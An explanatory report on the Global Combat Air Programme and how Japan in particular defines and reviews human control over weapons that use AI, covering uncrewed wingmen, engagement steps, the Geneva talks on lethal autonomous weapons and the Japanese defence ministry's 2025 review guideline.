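# Japanese and Italian Positions on Human Control of Weapons in the Global Combat Air Programme

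## The shared fighter and the decision to fire

The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) is a joint project of Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom to develop a stealth fighter for service from 2035. Software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) will assist its pilot. Uncrewed aircraft will fly with it, and some may carry missiles. All three governments hold that humans must keep control over lethal force. They are paying for a single aircraft, but they differ on where the limit lies and what legal standing it has.

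### Who is building the aircraft

Britain and Japan each had a fighter project before GCAP. Britain launched Tempest in 2018, and British ministers still use that name for the aircraft they expect to receive. Japan began work in 2020 on a successor to its F-2 fighter, which starts to retire around 2035. The leaders of Japan, Britain and Italy (by then Britain's development partner) announced a joint aircraft in December 2022, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Global Combat Air Programme*.

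The three governments run the programme through the GCAP International Government Organisation (GIGO), a treaty body headquartered in the United Kingdom. The founding treaty, the *Convention on the Establishment of the "Global Combat Air Programme"*, divides GIGO into a Steering Committee and the GCAP Agency. The Steering Committee has overall control and consists of equal numbers of representatives from each government. The Agency, staffed mainly by government officials, manages the work, divides the committee's requirements into contract packages and signs the contracts. Separate arrangements govern how the committee makes decisions.

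Those contracts are with Edgewing, a company owned in equal thirds by BAE Systems of Britain, Leonardo of Italy and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement Co. Edgewing's *The ABC of the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP)* (2026) describes the company as fully accountable for designing and developing the aircraft, and as its design authority for life, responsible for airworthiness and certification. The governments would therefore have to state any rule about who may launch a weapon as a requirement through GIGO, and Edgewing would have to build it into the software, cockpit controls and data links.

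The programme is still early enough for that to happen. In April 2026 the Agency gave Edgewing a £686 million contract, which Kington (2026) calls a stop-gap in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*. It kept the firms working until 30 June while the partners waited for Britain to publish its delayed defence investment plan. Japan, which is anxious about the 2035 date, criticised the delay. The British plan then committed £8.6 billion over four years, and on 3 July the Agency awarded Edgewing a second, 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion. That money pays for the rest of the concept and assessment phase and further detailed design, according to Edgewing's *Next stage of trinational fighter jet programme takes off with £4.6bn contract* (2026). The UK government's *Over £4 billion invested in next-generation fighter jet with new international contract*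 adds that the work includes "establishing its key requirements". The three governments are therefore settling what the aircraft must do during this contract, which runs to the end of 2027.

Canada joined as an observer on 21 July 2026, the first country to join after the three founders. In *New British prime minister gains early defense win with Canada fighter jet*, Young, Hepher and Plucinska (2026) report that observer status involves no financial commitment, though Canada could take a fuller part later.

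### A pilot, software and other aircraft

In older fighters, the person who fired a missile sat in the aircraft carrying it and had usually tracked the target on that aircraft's own sensors. GCAP ties that person less closely to both the aircraft carrying the missile and the sensors tracking the target. West (2026) reports in *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin* that Edgewing expects the fighter to give its pilot AI support and to direct drones and other assets as a "flying team captain". *Unlocking Sixth-Gen Air Power*, from the research institute RUSI, describes GCAP as the crewed-aircraft part of a larger British system that also includes uncrewed aircraft, new weapons and command networks. The partners have not yet decided who will be responsible for the drones that accompany the fighter.

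Such a drone is usually called an uncrewed wingman. It flies with a crewed fighter and may carry sensors or weapons. British plans are the furthest along. In July 2026 Pollard announced, in *Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry Luke Pollard MP keynote speech*, that Britain's wingman would be called StormFighter and would serve with the Typhoon, the F-35 and the future Tempest. A few days later the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said in a speech that the wingmen would carry missiles and fly "five at a time and 500 miles ahead of the Typhoon pilots controlling them", according to Langford's report in the UK Defence Journal. Streeting wants a demonstrator flying in 2027 and the wingmen in operation by the end of the decade, which would be several years before the GCAP fighter.

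Japan intends to field its wingman drone together with the first production fighter in 2035. The Ministry of Defense's August 2025 project evaluation, *令和７年度 政策評価書（事前の事業評価）要旨* (2025), requests about ¥4.9 billion to begin three years of concept design and lists advanced autonomy among the technologies the project must achieve. The ministry wants the drone to offset the larger air forces of neighbouring countries. Its *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026) also cites the shrinking population, which leaves fewer people to recruit, as a reason for "drastic unmanning and automation" across the armed forces. Larger neighbouring air forces and a smaller pool of recruits are both reasons to give each pilot more aircraft to oversee, but they do not determine who should decide to fire.

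Italy has made less progress so far. Roberto Cingolani, then head of Leonardo, spoke of converting one of the company's two jet trainers into an uncrewed aircraft or adapting a large drone from the Turkish manufacturer Baykar, according to Defense Magazine's *The GCAP programme for a new 6th generation fighter jet*. These were options raised by the company, not a government programme.

Before GCAP, Japan had fairly concrete ideas about what such a wingman would do in a fight. Jiji Press' *無人機が次期戦闘機を支援 AIで自律飛行、検討加速へ* (2021) lists detecting enemy fighters and missiles early, launching missiles, conducting electronic attacks and acting as a decoy. According to Shephard Media's *Japan to develop UAV that works alongside F-X*, the drone would at first fly ahead and find the target while the crewed fighter fired the missile, and would later carry its own air-to-air missiles. The ministry then had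 in mind three drones for each fighter. Once the drones were armed, the pilot would order, permit or merely watch a shot by another aircraft.

The pilot does not steer that machine. Airbus, which builds wingmen but has no part in GCAP, explains in *Everything you need to know about uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) that a person gives the aircraft tasks instead of flying it. Japan's defence procurement agency, the Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency, has worked on the same idea. In its *遠隔操作型支援機技術の研究*, a fighter pilot sends missions to several drones, and software on each drone works out a flight path and follows it. The agency tested this in flight with a helicopter standing in for the fighter.

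In *戦闘支援無人機へのＡＩ実装に向けての取り組み*, a presentation from the same agency, Ikeda describes more exactly where AI might fit in the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI might extract targets from sensor data between observing and orienting, and might choose the drone's next course between orienting and deciding. Neither example is a decision to fire, but the first determines which objects a pilot will be asked to decide about.

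Later versions of the fighter itself may also fly without a crew. FlightGlobal has quoted a speaker who forecast a formation of four Tempests, "three uncrewed and one crewed", and said designers were already building some of the groundwork into the aircraft. The speaker was speculating about a distant version, and thought that AI could not yet be relied on to replace the pilot at the centre of the formation.

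### One engagement in six steps

Engagement authority is the power to decide to use a weapon against a target, together with the design that determines who or what holds that power at each step. Suppose, for example, that a GCAP fighter is on patrol with an armed wingman some way ahead, and an unknown aircraft approaches.

1. **Detect.** The wingman's radar or infrared sensor picks up an object, and software turns the signals into a track with a position, a height and a speed. No human needs to act here, although a human will have chosen where the wingman flies and what it looks for.
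2. **Identify.** Software compares the track with transponder replies, radar emissions and known flight plans, and proposes a label: friendly, civilian or hostile. The pilot, or a controller on the ground or in another aircraft, can accept the label, reject it or send a second sensor to look.
3. **Select.** If there are several hostile tracks, someone or something must choose which to attack, and with which aircraft and missile. Software can rank the options for the pilot. It can also make the choice itself.
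4. **Authorise.** The holder of engagement authority permits the use of a weapon. At this point a human can apply the rules of engagement, the orders that say when a force may shoot, and can ask whether an attack would be lawful.
5. **Release.** The wingman's computer confirms that the target is within range and that the missile is ready, and the missile leaves the aircraft. The pilot may have to give a separate command for this, or the launch may follow automatically from step 4.
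6. **Abort.** Until release, anyone with authority and a working link can cancel the attack. Afterwards it depends on the missile. Some receive data in flight and can take an order to break off, while others home on the target without any further contact.

Diplomats and lawyers often call identifying, selecting and engaging a target the critical functions of a weapon. A pilot who authorises an attack on a target that software has found, labelled and ranked is relying on those three results, and may have only seconds to question them. Yet most political statements about human control seem to refer to this authorisation.

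The scope of an authorisation matters just as much. A pilot can approve one missile against one track, or attacks on any hostile bomber inside a given area for the next ten minutes. A human has authorised the attack in both cases, but in the second the software has to find the individual targets, and the human may never see them.

The curve of the Earth limits the range of the link between pilot and wingman, because most tactical radio travels in nearly straight lines. Two aircraft at 40,000 feet lose their direct path when they are roughly 560 miles apart, or about 420 miles if one of them descends to 10,000 feet. A wingman 500 miles ahead of its pilot, as in Streeting's description, is therefore near or beyond the limit of direct contact and would need a relay aircraft or a satellite. An enemy will try to jam any remaining connection. Designers must decide in advance whether an armed wingman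 that loses contact with its pilot will go home, continue the mission without firing, or carry out an attack that the pilot has already approved.

Jennings (2026), in *BAE Systems concepting Eurofighter control of CCAs for LTE*, reports that BAE Systems has used a Typhoon simulator to show how a pilot might control uncrewed wingmen in an operational scenario, and that one of its directors named GCAP as a later user of such work. BAE Systems' *Typhoon crewed uncrewed teaming* describes an earlier synthetic trial in which the company and its partner QinetiQ linked a Typhoon with a swarm of drones over existing military data links and tested the displays and the drones' ability to pursue goals. These trials address whether a pilot can direct several aircraft at once, but BAE has published nothing from them about how well a pilot judges targets while doing so. In *Collaborative combat aircraft*,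 the company also promises "meaningful human command and control retained throughout" but does not specify which of the six steps a human would perform.

### Three arrangements of human control

Military writers usually sort the possibilities into three arrangements, according to what the human does between the choice of a target and the launch.

In the first, commonly called "human in the loop", a human approves each shot. The system may find and propose targets, but it does not fire without approval.

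In the second, known as "human on the loop", the system attacks unless a human supervisor vetoes it. Warships have long had guns that can work this way against incoming missiles, because a crew would be too slow to approve every burst. How effective the veto is depends on the supervisor's time, information and connection to the system.

In the third class, a person switches the system on and sets its limits, such as an area, a period and a type of target, and the system then selects and attacks targets without further human action. The label "human out of the loop" is slightly misleading, since a person decided to launch the system. This class includes some loitering munitions that circle until they detect an enemy radar and then dive on it.

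One aircraft can support all three arrangements. A wingman might need human approval for each attack on a crewed aircraft, defend itself against missiles under supervision, and have an unsupervised mode for when its link fails. These modes may differ only in a few software settings. Widening the pilot's approval from one target to a whole area, or shortening the time allowed for a veto, can also gradually shift the aircraft from one arrangement to another without any change in hardware. A promise to keep a human "in the loop" is therefore vague until the government making it specifies which step the human performs, and for how many targets at a time.

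### The law and the Geneva talks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds all three countries whatever weapon they use. An attacker must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. None of these rules mentions autonomy, so states argue over how much human judgement the rules require.

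Much of that argument takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom all belong to it. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has met in Geneva under this treaty to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Any CCW member may take part, and the group can recommend rules but cannot impose them. It has not agreed on a legal definition of LAWS, and its latest mandate led up to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

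Without a common definition, each GCAP partner works from its own wording. Whether the three national positions permit one design depends partly on which of the six steps each government reserves for a human. It also depends on whether a government objects to using a weapon in a certain way or to developing it at all. A government that objects only to the use can buy an aircraft with an unsupervised mode and forbid its pilots to switch it on. An objection to development causes difficulty much sooner, while the partners are still writing the requirements and sharing the costs.

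## Japan's refusal to develop lethal weapons that act without humans

Japan's government has said for more than a decade that it will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, and since 2024 it has argued that other countries should not develop them either. The refusal applies only to weapons that operate "completely without human involvement", so it does not cover many weapons that choose their own targets.

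### From spoken assurances to written policy

Japan made the best-known version of this commitment on 25 March 2019. Nobushige Takamizawa, its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, told the opening session of a GGE meeting that Japan had not developed fully autonomous weapons systems and had no plans to do so, according to the Associated Press' *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019). He also spoke of the "positive effects" of autonomy under human oversight, such as saving labour and reducing collateral damage.

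Akimoto (2019), in *International Regulation of "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" (LAWS)*, traces this policy to May 2014, when an earlier ambassador, Toshio Sano, told a CCW meeting that Japan would research non-lethal autonomous technology for defence but would not develop fully autonomous weapons. Ministers then repeated the assurance in varying words in the Diet, Japan's parliament. In February 2018 the defence minister, Itsunori Onodera, said that his ministry had no plans to develop LAWS, but noted that countries had not agreed on what LAWS were. A month later the foreign minister, Taro Kono, ruled out "completely autonomous weapons that are out of human control". Kono's wording is narrower than Onodera's, since a weapon that no human can control is much rarer than one that picks a target by itself.

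These assurances included no definition and gave little reason. The government supplied both in May 2024, when the UN Secretary-General was collecting states' views on LAWS at the General Assembly's request. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations* (2024), dated 24 May, explains the refusal, which the government says it has "repeatedly stated", and adds that such weapons "must not be permitted internationally".

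In July 2024 the Ministry of Defense adopted its first general policy on AI, which Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) calls the *MOD Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in English. Its seven priority areas include uncrewed systems, command and control, and the detection and identification of targets from radar and satellite images, according to The Decoder's *Japan's defense ministry releases first AI policy to tackle shrinking population*. The ministry again said it had no plans for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and wrote that "human involvement in its use should be ensured". This put the commitment in the policy of the ministry that buys Japan's weapons. However, neither the strategy nor the working paper is a law. The working paper records the government's views, and the ministry can rewrite its strategy, as it did two years later.

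### The argument of the working paper

The Japanese government acknowledges that international humanitarian law (IHL) does not explicitly mention human involvement. It therefore cannot cite an existing rule that a person must approve an attack, and has to show that armed forces cannot follow the existing rules without human involvement. Its argument is roughly as follows.

1. IHL binds the parties to an armed conflict and does not bind machines. Only humans can be held to account under it.
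2. Without human involvement, a weapon may not operate as its users intend, and may harm civilians unexpectedly.
3. When a weapon operates completely without humans, it may be difficult to identify the commander or operator who is responsible for the result.
4. "At least in the present moment", lethal weapons of this kind "have not necessarily reached a stage of ensuring compliance with IHL".
5. Japan therefore does not intend to develop them.

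The fourth step is a judgement about current technology, and the government hedges it twice. Better sensors and more thorough testing might one day make that judgement false, and would also weaken the second step. The first step does not depend on technology, because even a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier could not stand trial. Japan could therefore concede that a fully autonomous weapon was accurate enough and still refuse to build it. But the government has not promised to do so, and the words "at least in the present moment" leave it free to reconsider.

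The argument about responsibility shows that someone must be in charge of the weapon, but not that someone must approve each target. If an officer launches a weapon that later selects its own target, investigators can still identify the officer and ask whether the launch was reasonable.

The ministry goes somewhat further on weapons operating as intended. It wants commanders and operators to know enough about a weapon to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it values human involvement as a way to prevent or correct malfunctions. But it does not require a person to take any particular action at the moment of firing. It writes that what counts as "meaningful" involvement may vary with the weapon's characteristics and performance, how forces are using it, and future technology.

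The ministry also judges the legality of an attack separately from the legality of the weapon used. Even if a force is suspected of breaking the law with a weapon that keeps humans involved and can be used lawfully, Japan's view is that an unlawful attack would not by itself make the weapon prohibited.

### Two categories of weapon

The working paper contains two descriptions of autonomous weapons, and much of the confusion about Japan's position comes from running them together.

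The broad category consists of lethal weapons that, once switched on, can perform all three critical functions (identifying, choosing and engaging a target) "without further intervention by an operator". Japan took this description from draft articles it proposed in 2023 with Britain and four other states, and uses it to define which weapons the Geneva talks cover.

Japan says it will not develop a narrow category of weapons, "autonomous weapon systems with lethal force that operate completely without human involvement".

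The word "further" distinguishes the two categories. Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition with thirty minutes of fuel over an area where the enemy keeps air-defence radars. Its software lets it attack only one type of radar, and it finds one and dives on it. The munition belongs to the broad category because nobody intervened after the launch, but it does not obviously belong to the narrow one, because an officer chose the place, time and type of target and answers to a superior for those choices. On a plain reading, Japan could develop this weapon without breaking its commitment.

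The clause on what should be forbidden internationally is more ambiguous. In it, the ministry adds that the weapons in the narrow category "do not involve an appropriate level of human judgment" and cannot be operated within a responsible chain of human command. The ministry may be describing what it means to operate without human involvement, in which case the ban might also cover a weapon whose operator pressed a button with no idea of what it would attack. Or it may be setting two extra conditions, in which case the ban would apply only to weapons that met all three.

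In the same paper, Japan also promises not to research, develop or operate any weapon whose use domestic or international law forbids. This includes weapons designed to attack civilians or kill indiscriminately, regardless of human involvement. The promise also covers research, whereas Japan's refusal concerning lethal weapons that act without humans mentions only development.

Press reports have often missed these distinctions. The headline of Jiji Press' *Japan renounces lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) refers to all LAWS. The article says Japan holds that the development and use of autonomous weapons systems "must not be permitted internationally", but omits the conditions the ministry had attached to that sentence, although it quotes the narrow wording correctly a few lines earlier. The following year, Gazete Makina's *Japan Requires Human Control for Artificial Intelligence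 in Defense* described the weapons that Japan would not support as those "that can select and fire at targets without human intervention". This description omits the word "further", so a reader could easily conclude that Japan had ruled out every weapon that picks its own target. Japanese officials are partly to blame, because they have used "LAWS" and "fully autonomous weapons" interchangeably for years.

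### What Japan wants for the remaining weapons

Japan wants states to restrict the other weapons in the broad category or reduce their risks, so that forces can use them lawfully. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs emphasises limiting the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. It suggests enforcing these limits with mechanisms that make a weapon destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

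These limits are set before launch. They restrict what software may decide but do not require a person to stay in contact with the weapon, so they would still work if an enemy jammed the link. Their weakness is that they rely on the commander's forecast. Thirty minutes over open sea carries a very different risk from thirty minutes over a port where ferries come and go. The ministry seems aware of this, since it calls predictable and reliable effects a prerequisite for appropriate human judgement. But its paper sets no maximum area or duration, so two governments could accept the principle while choosing very different limits.

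The government also argues that weapons with some autonomous functions, under human judgement and a responsible chain of command, can reduce human error, improve compliance with IHL and save manpower. The ministry has reason to save manpower, since its *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026) calls a reduction in Self-Defense Forces personnel "unavoidable" in the medium to long term. The claim about human error is weaker, because the ministry offers no evidence for it in the working paper and automation can also produce errors that a human crew would not make.

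Japan's refusal does not cover software that advises a person. Japan wants to keep the talks on LAWS separate from those on the responsible military use of AI, because armed forces already use AI lawfully in tools that support decisions. A program that labels an approaching aircraft as hostile and recommends a missile would therefore belong in the talks on responsible use as long as the pilot decides whether to fire, even if the pilot relies heavily on the label.

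### Is the promise too narrow to matter?

Campaigners have long wanted a wider ban. In 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic classified weapons by whether a human was "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Akimoto explains that they wanted to prohibit the last two groups, including weapons that a human supervises and can override. Japan's promise does not cover these supervised weapons, and Akimoto observed in 2019 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Japan can therefore be criticised for giving up only weapons that nobody had while keeping all those that armed forces were likely to want.

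The ministry's account of human involvement makes Japan's promise even less clear. It says that states should consider such involvement throughout a weapon's life cycle, which begins long before anyone fires it. People design, test and launch every weapon, so a literal reader could conclude that no weapon operates "completely without human involvement" and that the promise therefore forbids none.

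Japan's promise probably requires more than just any human act, since the ministry's references to appropriate judgement and a responsible chain of command would otherwise be pointless. The promise can still be meaningful even though the weapon does not exist yet. CCW members banned blinding lasers before any army had deployed them on a battlefield.

A wider ban that covered supervised weapons would need exceptions for the Aegis air-defence system, the Phalanx ship's gun and the Patriot missile. Akimoto lists all three as supervised weapons, and Japan relies on them for protection against missiles. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade controls, wrote in 2025 that the weapons people propose to prohibit are mainly those with the human out of the loop, so Japan is not unusual in leaving supervised ones aside. The main gap in Japan's position concerns weapons like the loitering munition, which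 a human launches within limits and then leaves to choose a target. Japan's wording does not settle how tight those limits must be before the human counts as involved.

Japan gives two reasons for not banning all weapons above a certain degree of autonomy. First, autonomy is a spectrum and the technology keeps changing, so a definition based only on the degree of autonomy would be hard to apply. Second, rules should concern weapons, because rules about autonomous technology as such might discourage civilian research. Japanese diplomats have worried about civilian research from the start. In 2014 Sano pointed to the robots that had worked at the Fukushima nuclear plant after the disaster, and in 2016 Japan told the CCW that technologies usable in LAWS had "a high affinity" with those under civilian development. Akimoto thinks Japan was also acting in its national interest, to protect its robotics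 industry and keep AI available for its own defence.

The first reason is a good argument against any scale that runs from "slightly" to "highly" autonomous. It is a weaker argument against a rule about functions, because an inspector could check whether a person approved each target, however sophisticated the software. Japan itself uses a scale when it defines the narrow category by the amount of human involvement. It sets the threshold at zero, which is the easiest point to define but the least likely to describe a real weapon.

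### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

The commitment has survived two years of rapid change in Japanese defence policy. In January 2025, Japan's disarmament delegation in Geneva still cited the May 2024 paper as the compilation of Japan's views (*自律型致死兵器システム（ＬＡＷＳ）に関する国際的な議論の現状*, 2025). That June, the defence ministry added a review procedure for AI in equipment under development, which the minister, Gen Nakatani, presented as an application of the July 2024 strategy (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*, 2025).

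*防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）* (2026), published in April 2026 by the ministry's advisory Defense Science and Technology Board, shows how much room the commitment leaves. The report carries a notice that it is not ministry policy. The board described uncrewed wingmen as aircraft that make autonomous attack decisions in cooperation with a crewed aircraft, and urged Japan to develop its own without falling behind the United States. It also told the ministry to apply the 2025 procedure strictly. These recommendations are consistent only if "autonomous attack decisions" and "completely without human involvement" mean different things.

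In September 2026 the defence ministry concluded from the war between Iran and the US-Israeli side that fighting with AI and large numbers of drones had become established, and that Japan's forces must not fall behind the speed of American decision-making (Jiji Press, *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*, 2026). Two months later the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, announced a replacement for the 2024 strategy. "We will not hesitate to make a necessary revision", he said, citing how quickly AI changes (Jiji Press, *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov*, 2026).

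The ministry released the new policy, the *Defense AI Vision*, on 27 November 2026. It repeats Japan's stated position that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026) reports that the policy also changes everyday use of AI, where the ministry wants people to do more than check what AI produces. They will set the AI's purpose and authority, supervise it according to the use and the risk, and intervene when necessary.

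The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), a Kyodo news agency report, treats the new text as stronger on human oversight because it replaces "human involvement must be ensured" with "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". The new wording is stronger on responsibility, but in practice a person who sets the limits and intervenes when necessary may be further from each decision than one who checks every output. The ministry insists that AI supports human judgement and that humans make the decisions, and it plans training against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. An implementation plan will have to specify at which stage of which missions people supervise and intervene.

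The ministry also has not worked out who would be responsible for mistakes, although responsibility is central to the 2024 argument. On 1 December 2026 Taku Yamazoe, a Communist member of the upper house who wants Japan to lead the drafting of binding rules on LAWS, asked who would be responsible if AI led to a wrong order or action. A ministry official replied that it was still studying the matter, according to the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (*自衛隊指揮ＡＩ導入やめよ*, 2026).

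The next test of Japan's refusal will be the revision of its three main security documents, due at the end of 2026. The current security strategy promises to take part in making rules on LAWS and also plans to strengthen uncrewed forces, according to passages quoted in 金子's *LAWS(自律型致死兵器)のCCW(特定通常兵器禁止制限条約)における規制に関する結論の可能性について* (2024). Jiji Press' *Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026) says the government will probably address "new ways of warfare" with AI and drones in the revision. CCTV's *“温水煮青蛙” 日本渐进式布局军用AI暗藏多重风险* (2026), which relays Japanese reports, says the draft plan calls for about 52,000 uncrewed systems over five years, including some 10,000 long-range drones for attacking ground targets. CCTV is China's state broadcaster and hostile to the policy, and the figures come from a draft, but buying anything close to that many systems would make it harder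 for people to approve every attack. The Cabinet adopts these documents, so a refusal written into them would carry more weight than one in a ministry's AI policy.

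## How Japan's defence ministry reviews weapons that use AI

Japan's Ministry of Defense checks its own projects against the country's refusal to develop lethal weapons that act without humans. It does so under its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*, in place since 6 June 2025. The ministry sorts projects by whether the AI can affect a weapon. If it can, the ministry reviews whether the project is legal and fits policy before work starts, then examines the engineering as the work proceeds.

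The MOD guideline is an instruction that project staff "should comply with" when they plan and run research and development. It is not a law, and the ministry says it will update the guideline over time.

The ministry wrote the guideline both to restrain weapons projects and to attract partners to them. According to Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), Nakatani announced it as a way to manage risk across all the ministry's research and development programmes and to let businesses predict what the ministry would ask of them, which he said should bring more AI into military equipment. Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, explains that businesses needed this because Japanese universities and civilian firms have long hesitated to work on defence, partly over the pacifist constitution and partly because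 they expect stringent regulation. He adds that the ministry wants allies to trust its information security, which Chinese hacking of its defence network has called into question.

### Sorting projects by what the AI affects

The ministry sorts projects by whether their AI's output affects a function "possessing destructive capability" in the system the equipment belongs to. If it does not, the project is low-risk. The project office checks its own work against the technical requirements at ordinary progress meetings, and nobody else has to review it. Every other project goes to the legal and policy review, and the ministry classes it as high-risk once it passes.

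It makes more sense to read "affects" broadly. Software that recommends a target can change where a missile goes, even though a person fires it. A project office might argue that such software is low-risk because the person's decision separates it from the weapon. But projects with a human in charge would then never reach the legal and policy review, even though that review checks whether a human exercises judgement over the weapon.

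"Destructive capability" also covers more than lethal force. Software that aims a gun at incoming missiles may never kill anyone, but the ministry would still review a project to develop it.

It is harder to tell where "the system" ends. Target-ranking software might run in the fighter while a drone carries the missile. If the ministry treated the two aircraft as separate systems, the software would affect no weapon in its own system, and the project would not be reviewed. The sorting of projects matters more because no independent body seems to check it. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), a short summary with diagrams by Japan's Ministry of Defense, shows a reviewing body beside the legal and technical reviews but not beside the sorting.

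### The legal and policy review

This review takes place while the equipment is still a concept, before the project starts. Reviewers examine the project office at a ministry meeting that takes overall decisions on AI equipment. They must include legal experts and the offices responsible for legal compliance. If they find the project ineligible, the ministry cancels it. Cancelling a project at this stage wastes little money, but the reviewers have only a description of the equipment to assess.

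Under Requirement A-1, which covers legal compliance, reviewers ask whether the concept provides for the IHL duties of distinction, proportionality (no excessive civilian harm) and precaution, the last at every point from choosing a target to attacking it. They also ask whether it includes measures against unnecessary suffering and whether any other rule of international or Japanese law prohibits it. The English text, a provisional translation, rules out projects that are "non-compliant" with the law, while the ministry's Japanese original rules out equipment for which compliance cannot be ensured. The Japanese wording is slightly stricter, because a project whose legality remained in doubt should also fail.

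Requirement A-2 rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons, which Japan rejects. A project meets the requirement if the equipment "is not an autonomous weapon with lethal force that operates completely without human involvement". The explanation below the requirement repeats the 2024 working paper's wording on an appropriate level of human judgement and a responsible chain of human command.

The English working paper left it unclear whether the missing judgement and the missing chain of command were extra conditions. The Japanese text of the guideline suggests that they are not. It refers to fully autonomous lethal weapons "that human involvement does not reach", and its grammar presents both absences as features of such weapons. "Does not reach" also differs slightly from "completely without", so a reviewer working from the Japanese could ask whether anyone can still influence the weapon,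 as well as whether anyone ever did.

The questions that reviewers must answer under A-2 are more demanding than the requirement itself. Japan's Ministry of Defense lists two:

- Does the concept allow an appropriate level of human judgement to intervene, and does it keep the weapon within a responsible chain of human command and control?
- Is the project something other than the development of a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement?

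If an operator does not know what a weapon will attack, the weapon might still pass the second question because a human launched it, but it should fail the first. On paper, the ministry therefore holds its own projects to a higher standard than the one Japan has announced abroad. How much higher depends on the meaning of "appropriate", which the guideline does not define.

### The technical review

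The technical review is meant to catch cases where a weapon's concept includes human control but the finished weapon does not provide it. Ministry staff with expertise in AI review the project office's work and consult outside experts when they consider it necessary. They meet before the project starts, before the ministry approves the design, before testing and before operations. They can judge only plans at the first meeting but should have test results by the last.

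The reviewers apply seven requirements, B-1 to B-7, of which three bear most directly on the decision to fire.

**B-1, human responsibility.** The designer must show that the operator can intervene and exercise control at an appropriate time and to an appropriate degree. The designer must also define which tasks belong to the software and which to the operator, and what the operator is responsible for. A "fire" button alone would not be enough. If the design gives a pilot two seconds to reject a target, for example, the designer must show why two seconds is appropriate.

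**B-2 (operator's understanding)** requires the designer to show that operators can learn how the system behaves and the limits of its performance, and that the design includes measures against excessive reliance on it. Operators who notice a malfunction must also have a way to get the system improved. An appendix suggests tools from the US Department of Defense, including a nine-question survey on how far people trust a system and understand its limits. The survey would be weak evidence by itself, because people can trust an unreliable system. A better test would be to give operators some wrong recommendations and count how many they catch.

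**B-4, verifiable data and algorithms.** The designer must document the methods, training data and algorithms well enough for someone to check them later. The research and development organisation, including any companies in it, must also name the person who will be accountable for the system. The ministry suggests documenting the data and algorithms with "data cards" and "model cards", standard forms that describe how engineers built a dataset or model and what its weaknesses are. It also suggests using software that estimates which inputs led to a particular prediction.

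The remaining requirements deal with bias (B-3), reliability and security (B-5), safety (B-6) and lawful operation (B-7). Some of the guidance is poorly suited to weapons. The appendix's tools for B-3, for example, are designed to find discrimination by race, gender or age. In a program that identifies aircraft, bias would more likely come from training data with thousands of fighters and very few airliners.

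B-6 requires a safety mechanism that reduces the risk of malfunction or serious failure, but it is vague about what that mechanism should be. The ministry could easily have been more specific. Earlier in the guideline, it reproduces the measures of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding American initiative that 58 states, including Japan, had endorsed by December 2024. One of those measures gives disengaging or deactivating a misbehaving system as an example of a safeguard. The ministry left that example out of B-6, so no requirement explicitly includes an off switch.

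None of the seven requirements has a numerical pass mark. The ministry cancels a project that fails the legal and policy review, but it has set no such rule for one that fails the technical review. It left the detailed procedures and institutional arrangements to separate rules, so the guideline alone does not specify how much evidence is enough.

### A wingman that ranks targets

Suppose the ministry proposes an uncrewed wingman with two air-to-air missiles. Its software, trained on recorded radar and infrared data, labels approaching aircraft, ranks the hostile ones by threat, and sends the list to the pilot of a crewed fighter. The pilot chooses a target and approves each missile. If the link fails, the wingman flies home without firing.

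The labels and the ranking influence which aircraft a missile will hit, so the project goes to the legal and policy review. Under A-1, the project office might have to explain how the wingman would tell a bomber from an airliner whose transponder has failed. On precautions, it could say that the pilot can send a second sensor to look and can cancel the attack before release. Proportionality is harder to show, because software that ranks threats does not factor in the town underneath them. The office would probably leave that judgement to the pilot, and would then have to show that the pilot sees what lies below. A-2 is easy to satisfy, since the pilot chooses every target and answers to a commander.

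A-2 would be much harder to apply if the office changed the concept to have a wingman that loses its link attack any hostile bomber inside an area the pilot approved beforehand. The reviewers would have to decide whether approving an area is an appropriate level of judgement. The guideline has no scale for this, and two sensible panels could reach different answers.

If the original concept passed, the designers would prepare for the technical review. For B-1, they might chart the pilot's task and the time available at every step from detection to abort. For B-2, they could put pilots in a simulator, place an airliner at the top of the list and count how many approve the shot. If many do, the pilot's approval is a poor safeguard and the display needs to change. It might hide the ranking until the pilot has looked at the sensor picture. Another of the suggested American tools gives each prediction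 a confidence score and an outlier score. These scores could show the pilot that an approaching aircraft resembles nothing in the training data.

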